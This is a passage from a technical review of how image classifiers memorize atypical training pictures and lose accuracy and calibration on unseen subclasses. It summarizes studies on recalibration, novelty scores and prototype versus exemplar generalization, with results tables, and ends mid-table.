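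On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training picture raised the chance of a correct label for a particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. When they trained new networks without the influential training pictures, accuracy on those 888 fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test pictures depended strongly on only one training picture.

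This resembles the exemplar model's treatment of the seabird, where a single stored penguin changed the label. Some of the benefit is less interesting, because almost all the pairs with an influence above 40 points were near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed different things that looked alike.

Little of the memorization happens in the last layer. Feldman and Zhang took the embeddings from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 pictures then had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already moved the unusual pictures close to others with the same label, so a new last layer could label them without being trained on them. A network can therefore behave like an exemplar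 model without comparing new pictures with stored ones.

Feldman and Zhang judged by eye that the memorized pictures were atypical. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) checked numerically whether memorized examples were atypical, using a network that labels sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. On average, 86% of the phrases in a positive sentence were positive, compared with 74% in the most memorized tenth of positive sentences and 95% in the least memorized tenth. Among negative sentences, the most memorized had a larger share of positive phrases than the least memorized, so the network did have to memorize the less typical sentences.

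Memorization doesn't always help. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it can lower accuracy when many of the training labels are wrong. Becker and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for embeddings that let the extra layer predict the random labels. The penalty raised a vision transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but even a weak penalty lowered the accuracy of another type of network on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorization helps most when the training data cover a category thinly. The results fit this explanation, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per category and ImageNet has about 1,300, but the two networks also differed in design.

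Memorizing rare examples may also help a network label new combinations of their features. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, showed mathematically that a linear model can correctly label an item with several rare features that never occurred together in training. If it had memorized one bird with flippers and another with shaggy feathers, it might recognize a shaggy bird with flippers. Neural networks did the same on simple data, but how well depended on their design.

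### Prototype and exemplar effects during training

An older simulation shows how learning common patterns first and individual items later could look like a switch from prototypes to exemplars. Baetu and Shultz (2010), in *Development of Prototype Abstraction and Exemplar Memorization*, trained 600 small networks on four invented categories, with 5 to 700 passes through the training items. Each item was a list of ten features, each with two possible values. The networks learned to reproduce the items rather than label them, so a low error meant an item had become familiar.

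Baetu and Shultz defined a prototype effect as smaller network error on items close to the category's prototype than on items far from it, and an exemplar effect as smaller error on trained items than on new ones. The exemplar effect grew with training in every condition. When the categories were reasonably well separated, the prototype effect on trained items shrank, and the exemplar effect was larger for atypical items, those far from the prototype, than for typical ones.

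The simulation produced both effects with one learning process, so the similar shift in Smith and Minda's students is not good evidence for two separate systems.

New items behaved differently from trained ones. The prototype effect on them grew with training, especially when the categories were well separated. If image classifiers behave the same way, longer training would close the gap between typical and atypical birds in the training set while widening it for birds the network meets later. (With badly overlapping categories the prototype effect reversed, because the networks confused the typical items with each other.)

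### Less accurate and more overconfident

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how accuracy and confidence change as pictures become less like the training data. Written as a formula, their distance-based atypicality of a picture *x* is:

*a*(*x*) = −max over labels *y* of log P(*x* | *y*)

P(*x* | *y*) is the density at *x* of the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for label *y*. The formula gives the label with the highest density. All the distributions have the same spread.

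The researchers divided the test pictures into five equal groups by atypicality. The networks were less accurate and had higher calibration error on the more atypical groups. They were also less confident about atypical pictures. But even among predictions with similar confidence, those for more atypical pictures were less often right, so a confidence of 0.9 is less reliable for an atypical picture than for a typical one.

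A bell curve around one average can be a poor fit for a category with several common but different kinds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with the average distance to the five nearest training pictures, and found broadly the same pattern.

They also proved a theorem for a much simpler case, logistic regression with two labels. The model adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability. The theorem assumes that:

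- the features follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, and atypicality is half the squared distance from its center;
- the true probabilities follow exactly the kind of formula that the model fits;
- the true weights are small, and there are many training examples, with far more examples than features.

Under these conditions, the fitted model is overconfident on average, and its overconfidence rises from each atypicality group to the next.

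Suppose, as a made-up example, that fitting to limited data makes every weight 20% too large. An input with a true sum of 0.5 should get a probability of 0.62, but the model gives 0.65. An input further out, with a true sum of 1.5, should get 0.82, but the model gives 0.86, a larger gap. At a true sum of 4, the gap shrinks to 1 point because both probabilities are close to 1. Few inputs reach that range if the weights are small, as assumed.

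The theorem describes a setting with no rare subclasses, where a single rule connects features to labels for all inputs. A model can therefore be overconfident about atypical inputs just because its data is limited, even when there is no hidden subclass it failed to learn. Deep networks meet few of the theorem's conditions, so the measurements are better evidence about them.

### Correcting confidence for atypicality

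*Temperature scaling*, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that more atypical groups need a larger number. Their alternative, atypicality-aware recalibration, computes a new score for each label:

new score for *y* = φ(*a*(*x*)) × log P(*y* | *x*) + *S*(*y*)

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The multiplier φ is calculated from the picture's atypicality using a quadratic formula with three adjustable numbers, and *S*(*y*) is a fixed bonus or penalty for each label. If a network gives a penguin probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for "bird", "mammal" and "fish", a multiplier of 0.5 with no bonuses or penalties lowers the probability of "bird" to 0.63.

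The table shows calibration error for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet.

| Group of test pictures | Original network | Temperature scaling | Atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical fifth | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Second | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Fourth | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Most atypical fifth | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

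The atypicality-aware method's gain over temperature scaling is almost entirely in the most atypical group, and it doesn't appear on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, both methods reduced that group's error from 0.371 to about the same level (0.105 for temperature scaling and 0.109 for the atypicality-aware method).

The label bonuses matter more when some labels are rare. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some labels have far more training pictures than others, a network correctly labeled 72% of pictures from the most common fifth of labels and 11% from the rarest fifth. Recalibration raised accuracy on the rarest fifth to 32% and lowered it on the most common fifth to 63%. Average accuracy across the five groups rose from about 44% to 50%.

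Those figures are for rare labels rather than rare subclasses. The largest bonuses go to rare labels, so penguins, which share the common label "bird", would probably gain little. A test on photographs of skin conditions is closer to the problem of subclasses, because each condition occurs on different skin tones. Without any information about skin tone, the method had an accuracy of 0.69 on its worst group. The original labels, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged, had an accuracy of 0.63 even on their best group.

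Some systems give a set of possible labels instead of one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two methods designed to include the right label in the set 95% of the time. Both met the target on average but missed it for atypical pictures. Adjusting the sets for atypicality and confidence brought the results for these pictures closer to the target. The average set shrank from 21.3 labels to 15.6 for one method but grew from 4.2 to 9.1 for the other.

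### Which differences go with errors?

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) identifies what is unusual about a picture, which distance in the embedding does not reveal. People compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three prototypical photographs of the same category and chose from 16 kinds of difference, such as pose, background, color and texture. One kind was "subcategory", meaning a distinct type or breed, such as a minivan among cars. The researchers then picked out the main difference for each photograph and compared it with the errors of 2,200 networks.

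Most networks had trouble with the same kinds of photographs. One vision transformer labeled 84% of the photographs correctly, but differences in texture, blocked views and unusual subcategories were each a little over twice as common among its errors as among all photographs. It therefore mislabeled roughly a third of the photographs that differed mainly in subcategory, but it had little trouble with unusual poses.

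Three features of the data limit what we can conclude about atypical subclasses. Subcategory was the main difference from the prototypes in only 586 photographs. The prototypes were the photographs that ResNet-50 labeled correctly with the highest confidence, so the standard of comparison came from a network, and people only described how other photographs differed from it. ImageNet's labels are also wrong more often for the kinds of photographs that networks mislabel, so some of the networks' "errors" may be correct answers.

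Even an ordinary object is harder to recognize in an unusual setting. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 260 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They measured the mismatch as the distance between the categories of the new and original objects, using the last-layer weights of ten image classifiers. A hen would be a close match if it replaced another bird and a distant one if it replaced a television.

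They tested 35 networks on 953,862 of these pictures. Every network became less accurate as the mismatch grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points between the closest and most distant categories, with a range of 9 to 19 across networks. The decline was still 9.9 points after the researchers allowed for the objects' size and position and for some cutouts and backgrounds being harder than others. Backgrounds evidently carry a good deal of information, since six representative networks still named the object's category 13.3% of the time after the object was removed, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

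The pattern is an average over 260 backgrounds, and for 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. The pattern also depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues measured it by the categories' positions in a dictionary-like hierarchy, accuracy fell and then rose again. They did not test whether their own measure matches people's sense of what belongs together.

Some of these errors occur even though the network has detected the object. A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and combines their information to choose a label. In some misclassified pictures, many patches still indicated the right category, which was almost always among the network's top five labels. A rule that sometimes switched to the second-ranked label, based partly on how tightly its patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the rule.

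### Is it rarity or atypicality?

Penguins are rare in most collections of bird photographs, and people also find them atypical, so a network's errors on penguins could be due to either rarity or atypicality. Many tests have this problem. In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) tested five early networks on strange-looking objects that people categorized correctly. The networks were wrong on 75% to 78% of these, compared with 44% to 52% of new but typical-looking pictures. Objects that look strange to people are presumably also rare in ImageNet.

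In Feldman's theory, the cause is rarity, meaning how few similar examples the network has seen. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that atypicality is more fundamental than frequency. It defines an atypical example as one with peculiarities unrelated to the features its category shares, which is not the same as one that people rate as atypical. *APEX* (2026) adds that some unusual examples are valid, while others are mislabeled or noisy. More data of the same kind can reduce a network's uncertainty about the valid ones but not about the noisy ones.

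ImageNet-X provides some evidence that rarity in the training data does not by itself explain which unusual members networks mislabel. In a sample of 12,000 training photographs, 128 differed from the prototypes mainly because they showed an unusual subcategory, and only 4 mainly because they were unusually bright. Networks nevertheless did well on unusually bright photographs and badly on unusual subcategories. This comparison is rough, because only 45 of the test photographs were mainly brighter than the prototypes. A change in brightness leaves an object's shape and texture mostly intact, while a different breed or model can alter both. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that blurring the training pictures made subcategory errors less common, although it added no examples of the unusual subcategories.

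An experiment could test whether rarity or atypicality causes the errors by varying the number of training pictures. One network would learn "bird" from 1,000 pictures of robins and 10 of penguins, and another from 10 of robins and 1,000 of penguins, with the same pictures of mammals and fish. If rarity causes the errors, the first network should do as badly on new penguins as the second does on new robins. If atypicality causes them, the first network should do worse on new penguins than the second does on new robins, even though each saw only 10 pictures of the bird it is tested on.

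A result of the second kind would not explain why penguins are harder. They might look more like fish or mammals than robins do, or differ more from one another in photographs. To test whether people's ratings of the photographs predict the network's errors, researchers could repeat the experiment with many subclasses, controlling for the number of training pictures and the similarity to other categories.

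## How do networks label subclasses they never saw, and how sure are they?

A network that has learned "dog" from 20 breeds will usually label a dog of another breed correctly. But it makes more errors on the new breed, and it assigns some of those wrong labels a probability close to 1. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2018) measured both effects by leaving whole breeds and species out of training. In one test, a network learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs of 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, then labeled 5 more dog breeds and 3 more cat breeds. In another, a network learned four animal groups (mammals, birds, fish, and a joint group of reptiles and amphibians) from half of the ImageNet subclasses in each group, and the other half appeared only in the test.

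The network was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier that had first been trained to recognize kinds of places. Over ten training runs, its average error rate on cats and dogs was 1.6% for seen breeds and 9.5% for unseen ones. On the four animal groups, it was 10.4% for seen subclasses and 29.1% for unseen ones.

Li and Hoiem also measured how often the network is wrong when it is almost certain. Their metric, E99, is the error rate among predictions with a confidence of at least 99%. For a calibrated network, E99 is below 1%.

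| Test | Error rate, seen | Error rate, unseen | E99, seen | E99, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Four animal groups | 10.4% | 29.1% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

A user who acted only on near-certain answers would therefore be wrong about 13 times as often on unseen cat and dog breeds as on seen ones.

Temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on seen breeds, lowered E99 on unseen breeds from 5.3% to 2.2%. The best results came from an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. If seven networks give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.05, the average is 0.71, so disagreement between networks lowers the confidence. With calibrated networks, the ensemble had an E99 of 1.3% on the unseen subclasses in both tests.

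The ensemble improved the confidence estimates much more than the labels. Its error rate on unseen subclasses was still 8.8% for cats and dogs and 27.4% for the four animal groups. Some of the improvement in E99 also has a drawback, because a less confident system gives fewer near-certain answers.

Li and Hoiem also tried a more targeted correction, which further lowered confidence for pictures that a separate program scored as unusual. They had to choose its strength using pictures of seen subclasses, and the best strength for those was usually zero. On another task, the correction worked well when they included some unfamiliar pictures in the tuning data, but a developer who had such pictures could train on them instead.

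Broad categories are much easier to tell apart when every subclass appears in training. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, trained a ResNet-18 on all 253 ImageNet subclasses in ten broad categories. It gave 96.5% of new photographs the right broad label. Most of its errors were between similar categories, and the most common was calling a truck a car, which it did for 17.7% of trucks. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the figures above.

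### Five datasets and five kinds of network

Su and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, using five datasets in which every broad category has both seen and unseen subclasses. The networks started from random weights and learned only the broad category labels. The broad categories were equally represented in the test.

Three of the five datasets come from ImageNet. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad categories, such as "dog", "fungus" and "building", with 383 seen subclasses and 3,872 unseen ones. Living-17 has 17 categories and Nonliving-26 has 26, and each category has two seen and two unseen subclasses. The fourth dataset uses photographs from iNaturalist. Its labels are 25 biological orders, and its subclasses are 3,427 seen species and 3,427 unseen ones. The fifth, CIFAR-100, has small pictures and served mainly as a check.

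The five kinds of network were AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ConvNeXt-T, a 2022 design. Only AlexNet and ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-100, so there were 22 combinations of network and dataset. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on the other datasets. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | Calibration error, seen | Calibration error, unseen |
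|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% | 4.5 | 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 10.3 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |

Across all networks, accuracy fell on unseen subclasses by 28.7 to 39.9 points on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet datasets, and by 7.4 to 12.8 points on iNaturalist. Mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 was about 61% accurate on the unseen subclasses but had a mean confidence of 82%, so it was overconfident by nearly 22 points. Half of the predictions for unseen subclasses on that dataset had a confidence above 93%.

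The networks probably lost less accuracy on iNaturalist because they trained on many species in each order. Each order had about 137 seen species on average, so an unseen beetle is likely to have a close relative in the training data. In Living-17, each label covers only two seen subclasses. The networks were still not well calibrated on iNaturalist. ResNet-50 was overconfident by about 10 points even on the species it had trained on.

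The vision transformer, a newer design, had the largest increase in calibration error on ImageNet-25 and Living-17. This is weak evidence about transformers in general, because it was also the least accurate of the larger networks on seen subclasses, and vision transformers usually need more training pictures than these datasets provide.

The increase in calibration error depends little on how the predictions are sorted into bins. When Su and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, the increase changed by at most 0.7 points. Every network also did worse on two other measures that use no bins.

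Confidence was also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on unseen subclasses. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for seen subclasses and 78% of the time for unseen ones. This figure would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. On iNaturalist, the figure fell only from 90% to 85%.

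Suppose a system labels only the images on which it is most confident and passes the rest to a person. On ImageNet-25, the error rate for the images it labels, averaged over all possible confidence cutoffs, was 1.1% for seen subclasses and 19.6% for unseen ones. Much of this increase occurs because networks make more errors on unseen subclasses overall, but the weaker link between confidence and correctness adds to it.

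### Unseen subclasses and damaged pictures

To test whether confidence always falls more slowly than accuracy, whatever makes the pictures difficult, Su and colleagues damaged test photographs of seen subclasses in 15 ways, such as adding noise or blur, each at five strengths. The objects and their correct labels stayed the same.

A fair comparison requires damage that lowers accuracy as much as the unseen subclasses do. Suppose the unseen subclasses lower accuracy by 30 points, while a certain blur lowers it by 20 points at one strength and 40 at the next. The matching strength is then halfway between the two, so the estimated loss of confidence is halfway between the losses measured at those strengths. Su and colleagues did this calculation for every kind of damage that could match the loss of accuracy and averaged the results.

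| Dataset | Kinds of damage that matched | Confidence lost to damage | Confidence lost to unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist | 3 | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Average | | 17.3 points | 9.9 points |

Accuracy on damaged pictures fell by about 28 points on average, so the network became overconfident on them too, but much less than on new subclasses. Someone who monitored only its mean confidence would be more likely to notice damaged pictures, such as those from a dirty camera lens, than a new kind of animal.

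The comparison used only ResNet-50, and the iNaturalist result is the least certain. Even at the lowest strength, most kinds of damage reduced accuracy more than the unseen species did, so only three kinds could be matched to the unseen species.

### Can recalibration or novelty detection help?

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. Su and colleagues chose the temperature using extra photographs of seen subclasses, as a developer would have to do before encountering any unseen ones. They also tried *vector scaling*, which adjusts each label's logit separately. The table gives calibration error for ResNet-50 in percentage points.

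| Dataset | Seen, original | Seen, temperature | Unseen, original | Unseen, temperature | Unseen, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

After temperature scaling, the network looked almost perfectly calibrated on seen subclasses, but its calibration error on the unseen subclasses of the ImageNet datasets was still 18 to 20 points. A developer who checked only the seen subclasses would wrongly conclude that temperature scaling had fixed the network's calibration. Vector scaling was slightly better than temperature scaling on ImageNet-25 and worse on the other three datasets.

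The temperature was too low for the unseen subclasses. The best temperature for seen subclasses was between 1.2 and 1.7, while the best for unseen ones was about 2 to 3. The kiwi's logits of 3, 1 and 0 give an original confidence in "bird" of 0.84. A temperature of 1.2 lowers it only to 0.79, while 2.5 lowers it to 0.57.

When Su and colleagues used the labels of the unseen subclasses to choose a temperature for them, calibration error on those subclasses fell to between 2 and 5 points. But the same temperature raised calibration error on seen subclasses to about 10 points, so a system would have to detect which pictures show unseen subclasses and apply the temperature only to those. Even then, dividing the logits by a single temperature changes no labels and mostly preserves the order of predictions by confidence, so it would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

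They tested three scores that might identify pictures of unseen subclasses. The simplest is low confidence. On the three ImageNet datasets, confidence was lower for a randomly chosen picture of an unseen subclass than for one of a seen subclass 72% to 74% of the time. On iNaturalist, the figure was 56%, barely better than chance. A confidence cutoff that flagged 5% of pictures of seen subclasses flagged only 12% to 16% of the unseen ones on the ImageNet datasets and 6% on iNaturalist.

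The network is slightly less confident about unseen subclasses even when it labels them correctly, but the difference is too small to be much help in identifying them. Su and colleagues checked whether low confidence identified unseen subclasses only because the network makes more errors on them. When they repeated the comparison with only correctly labeled pictures, the figures fell by at most 4 points.

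The *energy score* uses the total that softmax divides by, which is 23.8 for the kiwi. It revealed unfamiliar items about as well as confidence did on every dataset, even though this total resembles the summed similarity that the ratio rule discards in the exemplar model. Unlike in the exemplar model, nothing requires a network's total to track how familiar a picture is, because ordinary training depends only on the differences between the network's logits.

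The last score measures how far a picture's embedding lies from the nearest class center in the training data, adjusted for how spread out the embeddings are. Unseen subclasses scored as slightly *less* novel than seen ones. A randomly chosen unseen picture had a greater distance than a randomly chosen seen picture only 45% to 47% of the time.

Su and colleagues suggest that training on coarse labels draws all the subclasses of a category together, including those the network was not trained on. The score does not depend on which center is nearest, so a penguin whose embedding lies in the middle of the fish embeddings would have a short distance to the nearest center but be wrongly labeled a fish.

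### From big cats to dogs

The averages hide large differences between categories. The table shows some of the 25 categories in ImageNet-25, again for ResNet-50.

| Category | Seen subclasses | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Calibration error, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% | 80.6 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% | 60.0 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% | 17.3% | 56.3 |
| Beverage | 1 | 92.0% | 32.7% | 33.2 |
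| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% | 49.7% | 27.5 |
| Footwear | 4 | 86.7% | 59.7% | 20.6 |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3% | 81.3% | 7.0 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 2.2 |

Random guessing among 25 labels would be right 4% of the time, so the network did hardly better than chance on unseen big cats. It was also highly confident in most of its wrong answers about them. "Cat" is another of the 25 labels, so some of the errors may have been labeling a big cat "cat". Most people would consider that a less serious mistake than calling it a vegetable.

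The results for birds and dogs are much better. The network had learned "bird" from 34 kinds of bird, and it labeled 91% of pictures of other kinds correctly, with little overconfidence. Its errors could well include an unusual bird such as the kiwi.

Overconfidence on unseen subclasses tended to be lower in categories with more seen subclasses, with a rank correlation of −0.82 across the 25 categories. Su and colleagues also checked whether the categories with few seen subclasses were simply harder to recognize. They predicted each category's overconfidence from its accuracy on seen subclasses and from 1/√*n*, where *n* is its number of seen subclasses. The 1/√*n* term was a strong predictor, and accuracy on seen subclasses added nothing.

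However, the number of seen subclasses is a poor guide to any single category. The network did better on unseen footwear than on unseen vegetables, although it had trained on 4 kinds of footwear and 11 kinds of vegetable. The number is more useful for choosing a group of categories. Average overconfidence was 10.2 points in the half of the categories with more seen subclasses, compared with 21.6 points across all categories.

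The correlation may instead reflect the number of training photographs. Dogs had many more than big cats or fungi, so the network might do well on new breeds because it was trained on more pictures of dogs rather than on more breeds. Su and colleagues tested this by training new networks on one to four subclasses per category while keeping the number of photographs per category fixed.

| Subclasses per category | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Calibration error, seen | Calibration error, unseen |
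|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 1.9 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 4.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 3.2 | 25.8 |

Training on four subclasses per category instead of one, with the same number of photographs, raised accuracy on unseen subclasses by nearly 20 points. The gap in calibration error between seen and unseen subclasses fell from 30.6 to 22.6 points. This is good evidence that variety in the training data helps, although four subclasses is very few compared with 117 breeds of dog.

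With the added variety, the networks' mean confidence on unseen subclasses rose from about 59% to about 72%, assuming that almost all their calibration error there was overconfidence, as in the main experiment. Calibration improved because accuracy rose even more. Higher confidence on unseen subclasses would therefore be a poor sign of a network's calibration to someone deciding whether to trust it.

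People also extend a label more widely after seeing varied examples, as Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment showed. But the adults in that experiment could leave a picture out when they weren't sure, whereas these networks had to give every picture one of the 25 labels. We also can't tell from the number of seen subclasses alone whether the networks extend their labels by similarity to the kinds they trained on.

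### Does earlier training on other pictures help?

Engineers often start from a network already trained on a large collection of pictures. Su and colleagues tested this approach on ImageNet-25 with a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet labels. They kept its earlier layers fixed and trained only a new last layer on the coarse labels. None of the unseen subclasses was among those 1,000 labels.

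| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 | From random weights | Already trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on unseen subclasses | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Confidence lost | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Increase in calibration error | 19.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Chance that the distance score ranks an unseen picture as more novel than a seen one | 45% | 75% |

The earlier training hardly improved the labels for unseen subclasses, but it brought confidence closer to accuracy and made the unseen subclasses easier to detect. It also nearly removed the difference between unseen subclasses and damaged pictures in how much confidence fell with accuracy. For each point of accuracy lost, confidence fell by 0.52 points on unseen subclasses and 0.56 on damaged pictures. The large difference found without the earlier training may therefore be specific to networks trained from random weights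 on coarse labels.

The benefit could come from learning fine labels, such as individual breeds, or from learning about many more kinds of thing. Su and colleagues tested fine labels on their own, using Living-17, Nonliving-26 and CIFAR-100. The networks first learned to name the seen subclasses, and then a new last layer learned the coarse labels. The increase in calibration error changed by less than 6 points for every network, and hardly changed for ResNet-50. Fine labels for the same few subclasses are evidently not enough, so the wider range of pictures probably matters more.

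Each number Su and colleagues report comes from a single training run. A second run with different starting weights gave similar results, but it used the same division into seen and unseen subclasses, and another division could change the figures for small categories such as "bear". Differences of a point or two between networks therefore mean little, but accuracy fell by about 30 points on every ImageNet dataset, which is far too large and consistent a drop to be an accident of one run. They also didn't test people on the same pictures, so we can't say how many of the unseen subclasses a person would have labeled correctly.

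### What other recent tests found

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on unseen subclasses. The study compared ways to estimate a network's accuracy on unlabeled test pictures. The simplest method assumes that accuracy equals mean confidence, so its error is the gap between the two.

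Four of their ten datasets, including Living-17 and Nonliving-26, separate seen subclasses from unseen ones. On these, with two network designs and three training runs of each, the estimate was off by 9 to 11 points on seen subclasses and by 19 to 22 points on unseen ones. Both sets of test pictures included damaged photographs, which probably explains why the estimate was so far off even on seen subclasses.

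Another method in the comparison trains two networks separately and estimates their error rate from how often they disagree. On unseen subclasses, the estimate was off by 16 to 22 points, probably because separately trained networks often give an unfamiliar picture the same wrong label. If so, averaging more networks cannot remove all the overconfidence, which is consistent with the modest effect of ensembles on the error rate in Li and Hoiem's tests.

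The researchers got better estimates for unseen subclasses when they treated the labels from CLIP, a network trained much more broadly on captioned pictures, as the correct answers. These estimates were off by only 1 to 5 points. CLIP's training data probably included many of these subclasses, so they were unseen only for the network being tested.

How a network is trained can also affect how much accuracy it loses on unfamiliar pictures. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested classifiers that learn what the pictures for each label look like, whereas ordinary classifiers learn only to tell the labels apart. Their image classifier adds random noise to a picture, then tries to remove it using each label in turn. It chooses the label that led to the most accurate removal.

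In one of five tests, the networks learned to classify images of cells from three hospitals and then classified images from a fourth. This kind of classifier was 90.8% accurate on the fourth hospital's images, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary one. All the networks trained from random weights, so the advantage did not come from extra images. This is only indirect evidence that the method would reduce the drop that Su and colleagues measured, because a new hospital is not a new subclass. The comparison also covered only accuracy, and a more accurate classifier can still be overconfident when it is wrong.

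Vision-language models are trained on far more varied pictures than any of these classifiers, but they too can have trouble with unfamiliar kinds. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 such models photographs of about 100 well-documented insect species and 100 rare or possibly undescribed ones, mostly from Central and South America. The models had to name each insect's order, family, genus and species, and answer "Unknown" where they were uncertain.

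All 12 models did worse at naming the order, the broadest of these labels, for the rare species. OpenAI's o3 fell from 100 to 53 and GPT-4.1 from 100 to 49.5 on F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a model misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of photographs came from different sources and totaled only about 440. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

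Giving a model the option to answer "Unknown" didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the well-documented insects and handled 55% of the rare ones correctly, usually by declining to name a species. Claude 3 Opus scored 88% on the rare insects but did not name a species for any of the well-documented ones, so a model can score well on unfamiliar insects by being cautious about all insects.

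## Do networks extend a label by similarity or over the whole category?

A network can label an unseen kind of bird correctly for two different reasons. According to the *similarity hypothesis*, it gives an unfamiliar item the label of the familiar kinds that the item most resembles. An unseen subclass gets the right label if the most similar seen subclasses have that label, and otherwise gets the label of whichever other category has the most similar seen members. According to the *whole-category hypothesis*, the network has learned the features that define the category and applies the label wherever those features are present, however unfamiliar the rest of the item is.

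| Unseen subclass | Seen subclasses | Similarity predicts | Whole category predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | Songbirds, dogs | "Bird" | "Bird" |
| Penguin | Songbirds, dogs, seals | "Mammal" | "Bird" |
| Bat | Songbirds, dogs | "Bird" | "Mammal" |

The useful test cases for choosing between the hypotheses are animals like the penguin and the bat, which may look more like familiar members of another category than of their own. Both hypotheses predict "bird" for a finch, so testing finches doesn't help.

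The hypotheses are two ends of a range. An exemplar model that attends only to feathers labels birds exactly as a rule about feathers would, so the practical question is how many features affect the label. A network may also have learned a simple rule but the wrong one. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, give the example of a network that tells stags from polar bears by detecting foliage or snow. That network would be unable to tell reindeer from grizzly bears against the same background.

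### An experiment with daxes and feps

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test that separates the hypotheses. In their example, objects vary in color and shape, but only color determines the name. Green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps". The learner trains under one of three conditions and then names a green circle, a combination it has never seen.

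| Condition | "Dax" in training | "Fep" in training | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | "Dax" | "Dax" |
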